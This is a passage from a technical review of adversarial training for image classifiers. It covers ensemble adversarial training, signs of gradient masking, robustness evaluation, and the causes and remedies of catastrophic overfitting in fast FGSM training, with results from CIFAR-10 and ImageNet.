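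In these results, robustness to single-step attacks did not fully carry over to the black-box setting. Single-step examples made on an undefended network could still fool the trained models, although iterative examples transfer poorly, as Kurakin and colleagues had said. The training still gave some protection. When Tramèr and colleagues took the worst result from 20 transferred attacks, the error was 40.8% for the trained Inception v3 and 51.2% for an ordinary one.

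Iterative examples can also transfer well if the attacker trains a substitute with the same defence. Na and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20-layer networks, changing pixels by up to 16 brightness levels. A Step-LL-trained network was 55.8% accurate on iterative examples from an ordinary network, but 28.5% accurate on those from another Step-LL-trained network. With 110 layers, copying the defence no longer helped the attacker. Accuracy was 70.5% on examples from an ordinary network and 73.2% on those from a Step-LL-trained one, but it fell to 27.9% when the substitute was trained with the method described next.

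### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum is possible because the network being trained generates its own attacks. To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other, already trained networks. Those networks' weights are fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken these examples and has to classify them correctly.

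For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues randomly chose whether to compute the Step-LL examples on the network being trained or on one of the fixed networks. They then tested the trained network with attacks computed on three other networks not used in training. The table gives top-1 error rates for Inception v3 under perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel.

| Training | No attack | Step-LL, on the network itself | Worst of 20 transferred attacks |
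|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The worst transfer error fell by about seven points, while error on clean images rose by about two. Error under the white-box Step-LL attack also rose, because fewer of the training examples came from the network itself. Adding a third fixed network barely helped further against transferred attacks, so the benefit seems to come mainly from using fixed networks at all, not from the variety of examples.

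Gradient masking also decreased. Step-LL reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss with two fixed networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. A two-step attack was again stronger than R+Step-LL, as expected when the gradients are useful.

The network had useful gradients but was still not robust. Its error rates under white-box iterative attacks and R+Step-LL were similar to those after plain Step-LL training. The fixed networks supplied only single-step examples, and training never included the stronger perturbations that an attacker with full access to the network's weights can find.

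Tramèr and colleagues proved a guarantee for transferred attacks. With enough training data, a network that resists attacks from the fixed networks used in its training also has limited error on a future transferred attack, if the new attack is not much stronger on average than the training attacks. Their Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, where it faced only black-box attacks.

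Much stronger transfer attacks soon appeared. Tramèr and colleagues report in an April 2020 note that the best of them reduced this network's accuracy to 22%. They add that researchers had by then superseded their own method by training ImageNet networks on multi-step attacks, which gave some white-box robustness.

Na and colleagues tried a related method, cascade adversarial training, which adds iterative examples computed on an already adversarially trained network. Accuracy under iterative FGSM at 4 brightness levels rose from 9.2% to 33.4%, while accuracy under FGSM at 16 levels fell from 95.2% to 66.7%. Adding a penalty that kept the network's internal representations of clean and perturbed images close together raised the iterative figure to 42.5%. Stronger attacks at almost the same budget reduced the defended network's accuracy to about 16%, compared with over 70% for a network trained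 on PGD examples.

### Signs of masked gradients

That last comparison comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They list five signs that a defence blocks the search for adversarial examples without removing them:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should never do worse, so it has probably got stuck.
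- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With unlimited changes, an attacker can turn any image into one of another class.
- Random sampling inside the box finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

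Networks trained on single-step attacks show some of these signs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Na and colleagues, FGSM did less damage with a perturbation of 16 brightness levels than with one of 2. On ImageNet, transferred examples fooled the network more often than the white-box Step-LL attack did. But a twenty-step white-box attack fooled the same network on 98.5% of images, far more than any transferred attack did. The masking hid adversarial examples from single-step attacks but hardly affected the longer search, so a proper iterative attack will reveal such a network's weakness.

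Other defences block iterative attacks as well. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were all said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking that comes from a defence's design rather than from training. The team broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

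*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three ways a defence can obstruct gradients, and a way around each. Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. The attacker can run the network normally but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence randomly changes the input, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Defences that run a long internal loop can make gradients vanish or explode, and the attacker can rewrite the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

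One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its creators reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding made adversarial training worse. The original results already showed one of the five signs, since a transferred attack lowered accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack only to 80%.

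Of the defences Athalye and colleagues examined, only PGD training and cascade adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients. They could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what its paper had claimed, although the claim for cascade training was much weaker.

A defence without these signs may still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as a sufficient test, because the five signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had already warned. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), for example, uses these checks as evidence that its single-step-trained networks are truly robust. The networks pass two of the most important checks, since iterative attacks beat FGSM and white-box attacks beat black-box ones. These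 results rule out the failure seen on ImageNet in 2017, but not every other kind of masking.

The degree of gradient masking also varies between networks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several ways to measure it, so that researchers can compare networks without designing a new attack for each. It distinguishes a robust network, whose decision boundary lies farther from the image, from a masked one, in which only the direction of the gradient has changed.

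### What a convincing test requires

Athalye and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence to define a realistic threat model and make a specific, testable claim, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. The threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because a network is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

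They also require adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the tester runs several attacks, an image should count as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack fools the model on the first half of the test images and another fools it on the second half. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can use both.

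*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds ways to check the attack. The loss should mostly rise from one step to the next, and a tester can plot the success rate against the number of steps to see whether it levels off. The tester can also run the attack with a very large budget. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a defence still scores well at that budget, the attack is broken.

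Standard PGD can level off too early. Croce and Hein ran it with momentum for 1,000 steps on robustly trained networks, and at all seven step sizes they used, it tended to stall at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the popularity of AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD, to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

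However, AutoAttack does not replace an adaptive attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that uses no adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 as the researchers adapted their attack to it.

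| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a version that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new, and two existing tests would also have revealed the problem. The first was to plot the loss surface, which was full of spikes that a gradient-based search cannot easily get past. In the second, Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image definitely had an adversarial example nearby. The attack in the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

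Attacks can also contain mistakes. One of the defence's creators found a bug in the first version of this evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times the limit. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original network. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that many robustness tests still rely on unverified attack code and give attacks unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them, so researchers can choose a reliable one before they test a defence.

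## When does FGSM training work, and when does it collapse?

By 2020 most researchers had dismissed FGSM training because the networks it produced failed against iterative attacks. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a small change could make it nearly as effective as PGD training. But with a larger budget, a larger step or a longer training run, the network can still lose all its robustness within an epoch (one pass through the training data).

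### Starting from a random point

For each image, Wong and colleagues run PGD with a single large step. They change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and +ε, compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. They then cut any total change larger than ε back to ε. The idea for the random start came from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient and starts each batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one. A perturbation computed for other images is unlikely to be a good starting point, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came from starting anywhere other than zero. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

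| Training | No attack | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The best FGSM version came within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. Much of both methods' speed came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With its original settings, PGD training took about 83 hours on the same hardware.

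Because FGSM is a weak attack, the apparent robustness of networks trained on it could come from gradient masking. To rule this out, Wong and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST digits, one with random-start FGSM and one with PGD, and used an exact solver to check every allowed perturbation up to ε = 0.1. The solver proved 96.8% of the test digits safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The same check is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for their robustness still comes from testing them with attacks.

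Tramèr and colleagues had already added a random step before the gradient step, but it moved every pixel by exactly half the perturbation budget, leaving only the other half for the gradient step. When Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks this way at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. When they instead drew the starting point uniformly from the whole ε-box and took a full gradient step, the average rose to 86.2% and the standard deviation fell to less than one point.

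### What happens during the collapse

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, while accuracy under the single-step training attack stays high or rises. The network has overfitted to the training attack, so it loses robustness to PGD even on the training images, whereas ordinary overfitting is a gap between performance on training and test images.

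Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the event in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Besides accuracy, they tracked how much the input gradient changes inside the box of allowed perturbations. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average over images x and random perturbations η from the box of

cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

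The cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away equals 1 if the loss is linear across the box of allowed perturbations, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation. A value near 0 means that the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the rest of the box. FGSM training collapsed around epoch 23.

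| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For the 22 epochs before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. FGSM was therefore almost as strong a training attack as PGD, and the network became robust. Training can thus work as intended for a long period and then abruptly enter the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described.

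Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network many times per epoch to examine the collapse more closely. In three runs of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, with most of the fall occurring in only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% during the steepest part of the fall. This rise would be expected if the training attack had stopped working, because the network would then in effect be training on clean images.

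Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction dropped from 0.79 to 0.32, which gave some warning. The network tended to fail first on the images it had classified by the smallest margin, and the order was similar in a second training run.

Because the collapse is sudden, one can stop training just before it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped when accuracy dropped. This gave the zero-start run 38.86% robust accuracy, but the network had not finished learning and labelled only 71.14% of clean images correctly. The attack must also be strong enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, which would have looked like improvement.

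### Why does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues attributed the success of random-start FGSM to the variety of its training examples. From a zero start, FGSM changes every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε. With Tramèr and colleagues' random step, each pixel changes by −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues suggested that a network trained on such examples becomes robust only to changes of those exact values, so training examples must cover the whole range from −ε to +ε. The failure of the 16/255 step seemed to fit this explanation, since a pixel that starts anywhere in the allowed range and moves by twice the budget always ends at the edge. The perturbations that PGD found against collapsed networks also seemed to fit, since they tended to change pixels by amounts between those values.

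Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether adversarial training needs examples from the interior of the box by restricting PGD training to the corners. They ran ten-step PGD as usual, then pushed every pixel change to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. A network can therefore become robust without training on interior examples, as long as the attack finds harmful corners.

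Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli reached the same conclusion in experiments with FGSM training. They started from a random corner of the box and used a step of 1.5ε, so that every pixel ended at one of four values, −ε, −ε/2, ε/2 or ε. The best network trained this way had 42.72% robust accuracy, compared with 42.69% for the best network trained with a uniform random start. In another experiment, they added the gradient step to one random point but computed the gradient at a different one. The perturbations varied as much as before, yet training collapsed earlier the farther apart the two points were.

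Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. When the random change and the gradient step have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and when they have the same sign, the limit of ε cuts off the excess. For an image with n pixel values, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

√n · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

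Plain FGSM always produces a perturbation of length ε√n. With the recommended step α = 1.25ε, the formula gives 0.89ε√n, which for a budget of 8/255 matches a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. With α = 2ε, the length is again ε√n and the benefit disappears, as it did in the experiment with the 16/255 step. The error in FGSM's straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so shortening the perturbation by 11% reduces the error by about a fifth.

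If perturbation length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. With early stopping in all three cases, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35% for plain FGSM with the shorter step, 45.60% for FGSM with a random start, and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full-length step.

Later experiments suggest that length is only part of the explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs, compared with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30, and found that plain FGSM collapsed with steps of 6/255 and 7/255 as well as 8/255. Only steps of 5/255 or less avoided collapse. They also lengthened random-start perturbations to match plain FGSM's. Training on these did not collapse with a step of 0.75ε at a budget of 8/255, so their direction must have helped. Smaller steps keep the perturbation closer to the direction of the random start.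 But perturbations closer to random noise are weaker attacks, and the networks trained on them were less robust.

They then tried leaving out the final cut-off at ε, so that pixels could end up beyond the budget. This raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training now avoided collapse up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. By the same calculation as above, perturbations without the cut-off are about 15% longer than plain FGSM's when α = ε, so short perturbations cannot explain their success. N-FGSM, a later method, goes further and draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget.

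A third account is that the random start helps training recover from collapse but does not prevent it. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), random-start training also overfits to its attack from time to time, but it recovers within a few batches because the random start helps it find useful attack directions again. The paper tested this by training a network with plain FGSM and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. That network ended up robust despite several collapses, while the random-start network trained for comparison failed after around 15,000 batches.

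Longer runs also show that a random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. In a 200-epoch run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021), a random-start network lost its robustness at epoch 22, regained it around epoch 45 and lost it for good soon after epoch 70.

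Even short runs collapse again when the perturbation budget ε is larger. With 30 epochs and a step of 1.25ε, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM training worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. At 16/255, early stopping gave 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

### How one filter can cause it

Small networks can collapse too, so the collapse doesn't require the capacity that modern networks have to bend the loss around every training image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 × 3 for each colour, that the network applies at every position in the image. The results pass through ReLU units to a final layer, which adds them up. When trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, this network collapsed around epoch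 6 in the same way as ResNet-18.

One of the four filters had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights and those connecting it to the output grew until it dominated the network's predictions. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

The reason lies in which ReLU units are switched on. A unit contributes to the input gradient only if its result is positive. For a network with a single filter whose output weights all have the same size, gradient alignment reduces to a count of positions:

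alignment = B / √(C · N)

Alignment is B/√(C × N), where C is the number of positions where the filter is on for the clean image, N is the number where it is on after adding noise, and B is the number where it is on both times. On clean images, the Laplace filter's outputs were mostly slightly negative, so it was off almost everywhere. A little noise turned it on at nearly half of the positions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 positions, the filter is on at 20 for the clean image, 500 for the noisy one and 15 for both. Its alignment is then 15/√(20 × 500) = 0.15. An ordinary filter that is on at 500 positions each time, 480 of them shared, has an alignment of 0.96.

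FGSM computes its gradient at the clean image, where the Laplace filter's output is close to zero. As soon as the pixels change, the filter responds in many places, and the loss then depends on gradients that FGSM did not compute.

The same analysis helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a wide one-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 for any perturbation budget, and close to 1 for small ones. ResNet-18 started at 0.85. The loss is therefore linear enough for FGSM's single step to work when training begins, and it loses this property as the network learns certain features. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

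### GradAlign

If lost alignment makes the attack fail, training can try to preserve it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the loss on FGSM examples:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is again a random point in the box, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It resembles the curvature penalty CURE but ignores the gradients' lengths, and it avoids the iterative search that the local linearity regulariser LLR uses. The table, from the appendix of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper, shows accuracy under 50-step PGD for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs without early stopping. Each network was attacked at the same budget it was trained with.

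| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets and in runs of up to 200 epochs. On the SVHN house-number dataset at 8/255, it reached 42.08% robust accuracy, compared with 52.08% for ten-step PGD training and close to zero for FGSM with or without a random start. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's CIFAR-10 figures to 44.54% and 20.56%. The random-start network's figure at 8/255 fell by a similar amount, to 42.80%, so GradAlign did not seem to rely on gradient masking.

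The GradAlign penalty did not significantly improve robustness without FGSM examples in the training data. A steep linear loss has perfect gradient alignment but is still easy to attack. GradAlign therefore only keeps FGSM effective, and training on the FGSM examples has to flatten the slope. The penalty's exact form matters less at small perturbation budgets. FGSM training with CURE in place of GradAlign also avoided the collapse, reaching 47.25% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 25.38% at 16/255.

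GradAlign's main drawback is that it made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training, because lowering its penalty requires differentiating through the input gradients. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust and needs only one more gradient per batch than FGSM, so GradAlign was worth the extra computation only at larger budgets.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared the methods under identical conditions, training each for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, which works like early stopping. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 42.49% for plain FGSM training, 48.27% for random-start FGSM, 52.87% for GradAlign and 54.17% for PGD training with averaged weights. Random-start results varied widely between runs, with a standard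 deviation of 5.33 points. GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM and about four-fifths as long as PGD training.

### Decision boundary distortion

Gradient alignment describes the loss, but Kim and colleagues looked at the labels a network predicts along the attack direction. They found that after the collapse, a network often classified both the clean image and the full FGSM example correctly but mislabelled points between them, as in the earlier toy example. They called this decision boundary distortion.

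One experiment used images that the network labelled correctly both unaltered and after a full FGSM step. It measured the share of these images that the network mislabelled after at least one of 100 shorter steps in the same direction. During random-start training, this share rose when robustness to PGD disappeared and fell again when robustness returned. It stayed at zero throughout two-step PGD training.

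Kim and colleagues concluded that the fault lies in the fixed size of the step, and that its direction can still be useful. Their remedy keeps the single gradient but checks points along the way:

1. Compute a random-start FGSM perturbation δ.
2. Run the network on the image with one third, two thirds and all of δ added (for three checkpoints).
3. Train on the smallest of these perturbations that causes an error. If none does, use all of δ. If the network already mislabels the unaltered image, train on that image.

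The checks need only forward passes, which are cheaper than computing gradients. The table compares the methods after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| FGSM with three checkpoints | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
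| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The checkpoints prevented the collapse and added little training time. Because the method often trains on reduced perturbations, Kim and colleagues tested whether a smaller average size would be enough. They repeated random-start training with the budget in each epoch set to the average size their method had used, and the network still collapsed. The method therefore prevented the collapse by choosing the size separately for each image.

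The checkpoint method does less well when compared with networks trained for a shorter time. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* compares fast methods that were all trained for 30 epochs, except plain FGSM and one other. The checkpoint method had 33.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.1% for training with a random start, which had not yet collapsed, and 46.8% for GradAlign. Its accuracy on clean images was much higher, at 87.8% compared with 78.0% and 79.5%, probably because many of its training examples are only slightly perturbed.

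Whether distortion causes the collapse is less certain. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed a plain FGSM run batch by batch, starting from epoch 12. Accuracy under PGD began to fall after about 140 batches and had reached zero by about batch 392. During this decline, FGSM perturbations of every length they tested became less effective. Short ones became the most damaging only afterwards, with accuracy lowest at about 20% of the full step, or less than two brightness levels. In this run, the network lost its robustness before the mislabelled interval appeared along the FGSM direction.

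They also found a collapse without any such interval. They trained a network on examples from a single step of DeepFool, which sets the length of each perturbation by estimating the distance to the decision boundary. Robustness started to fall at epoch 36 and was gone by about epoch 65. Larger perturbations remained more harmful than smaller ones throughout, but the attack's own perturbations shrank until they no longer fooled the network. Distortion, which a fixed step size makes possible, is therefore only one of the ways a training attack can become harmless.

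### Budgets at which training did not collapse

The largest budget FGSM training can handle depends on the dataset and the length of training. The table gives the largest tested budget at which the final network was still robust. The first row comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who used a random start and a step of 1.25ε, and the second from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who used a step of ε. The ImageNet row comes from one run each at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255.

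| Training run | Plain FGSM | FGSM with a random start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30 epochs | 6/255 | 9/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | 5/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 6/255 | 4/255 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet using FGSM with and without a random start, and neither version collapsed at perturbations of 2/255 or 4/255. Without the random start, robust accuracy was 42.1% at 2/255 and 30.6% at 4/255, slightly higher than with it. GradAlign did not improve the results. Wong and colleagues had reached similar accuracy using a random start in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for "free" adversarial training. These perturbations are much smaller than the 16/255 at which Kurakin and colleagues had tested single-step training on ImageNet, but the Kurakin networks also failed against iterative attacks at 2/255 and 4/255.

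At 6/255, the usual pattern reversed. Plain FGSM training kept 20.6% robust accuracy, while the random-start network collapsed around epoch 3 and ended at 0.1%. A random start shortens the perturbation, so under the length account the random-start network should have been less likely to collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the run with other random seeds, so the reversal could be an accident of one run or a real difference between ImageNet and the smaller datasets.

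## What causes the collapse, and can it be prevented?

Researchers can now trigger the collapse on purpose and prevent it in most standard experiments, but they disagree about what starts it. Low gradient alignment and a distorted decision boundary are signs that the training attack has failed. Neither explains why the loss begins to curve in a network that was robust for twenty epochs.

### Inducing a collapse with added patterns

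Robust features are hard to learn, and accuracy on clean images rises during the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, therefore suspected that the collapse lets training reach a low loss without those hard features. Nobody can list the easy and hard features of natural photographs, so they added an easy feature of their own. Each CIFAR-10 image x with label y became

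x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is a fixed pattern for class y, made of broad light and dark areas with every value +1 or −1, and β is its strength. All ship images carry one faint pattern and all frog images another. A simple linear classifier can detect these patterns, but an attacker can erase them whenever the budget ε is at least β.

The team trained networks with plain FGSM at several budgets. At 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images did not collapse. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on their strength:

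- If β was much smaller than ε, robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images. The network ignored the patterns.
- If β was much larger than ε, the network classified images by the patterns alone and was robust, because the attack could not erase them.
- If β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

The team also induced the collapse on CIFAR-100, on images of house numbers and on two datasets derived from ImageNet. It also happened with a larger network and with perturbations limited by their Euclidean length.

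Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set β to 8/255 and ε to 6/255, then tested each network on three sets of images to find out which features it used. One set had the correct patterns, one had none, and one had shuffled patterns, so that every ship might carry the frog pattern. A network that relies only on the patterns should do well on the first set and fail on the other two.

Ordinary training produced such a network, with accuracy near 100% on the correct patterns and near zero on the shuffled ones. PGD training produced a network that used both sources of information. It did better than chance on all three sets, and best when the patterns were correct. FGSM training behaved like PGD training until the collapse around epoch 8. After that, accuracy on the original and shuffled images dropped, as if the network had been trained without any attack.

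Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse happens because the network takes a shortcut. While the attack works, the patterns alone are not enough, and the network has to combine them with harder, more robust features from the photographs. Once the attack fails, the network no longer needs those features to keep the training loss low, and it loses them.

On this account, the attack fails because combining the two kinds of features makes the network more non-linear. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD training but kept rising under FGSM training, to about 100 times the PGD value. A control experiment supports this explanation. The team removed the part of every photograph that overlapped with the patterns, so that a classifier could separate the classes robustly using the patterns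 alone. After this change, none of the earlier combinations of β and ε caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

These experiments show that an easy, fragile feature can cause a collapse. It is less clear whether such features cause it in unmodified images, because nobody has identified a natural counterpart to the added pattern. Curvature does change in the same way on ordinary CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Removing fine detail from the images also prevented the collapse at that budget, and FGSM training then reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 49.7% for PGD training on the same filtered images. At 16/255, filtering did not prevent the collapse, and robust accuracy was again zero.

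### Forgotten cross-class features

Some features belong to several classes, as wheels belong to both cars and trucks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that adversarially trained networks first learn such features and later discard them. In a picture of a car, the wheels help the network rule out frogs and ships, but they also raise the score for "truck". Once the loss is small, training can reduce it further by making the network rely on features that only one class has.

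They measured this in the last hidden layer, treating each unit as a feature. For each class, they multiplied every unit's activation on adversarial examples by the weight connecting it to that class, then averaged over the examples. This gives each class a list of how much each feature contributes to it. They compared the lists of every pair of classes by cosine similarity and added up the positive values. Each pair is counted twice, so the maximum score for ten classes is 90.

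During PGD training at 8/255, the score was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end. After a collapse in single-step training, it was 2.1.

This is a correlation, since Wei and colleagues did not test whether preserving cross-class features prevents the collapse. Their PGD-trained network's score also fell by almost two thirds, but the network kept 42.5% robust accuracy, so losing these features does not by itself eliminate robustness. After the collapse, the network is in effect training on clean images, and ordinary training also gives low scores, at least on clean images. The score of 2.1 could therefore be a result of the collapse.

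### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone plants a small pattern, called a trigger, in a model's training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see the collapse as a weak backdoor. They argue that the network learns to identify the correct class from a faint pattern in the FGSM perturbations, as in label leaking, and that this also explains the loss of robustness.

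One test of the idea used a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that rewards perturbations for differing from that average. Without the term, random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 collapsed and ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the term, it did not collapse and ended at 14.76%.

This intervention's success suggests that class-specific patterns contribute to the collapse, though the extra term could also stabilise training in some other way. Other measurements fit this explanation less well. Perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct before the collapse and overlapped completely after it, the opposite of what a strong trigger would produce. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation,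 and that the network's predictions on FGSM examples of one class are unusually uniform.

The comparison led to two remedies from research on backdoors. The first was to fine-tune a collapsed network on unaltered images for one epoch. FGSM training could then restore the network's robustness, but the collapse tended to return.

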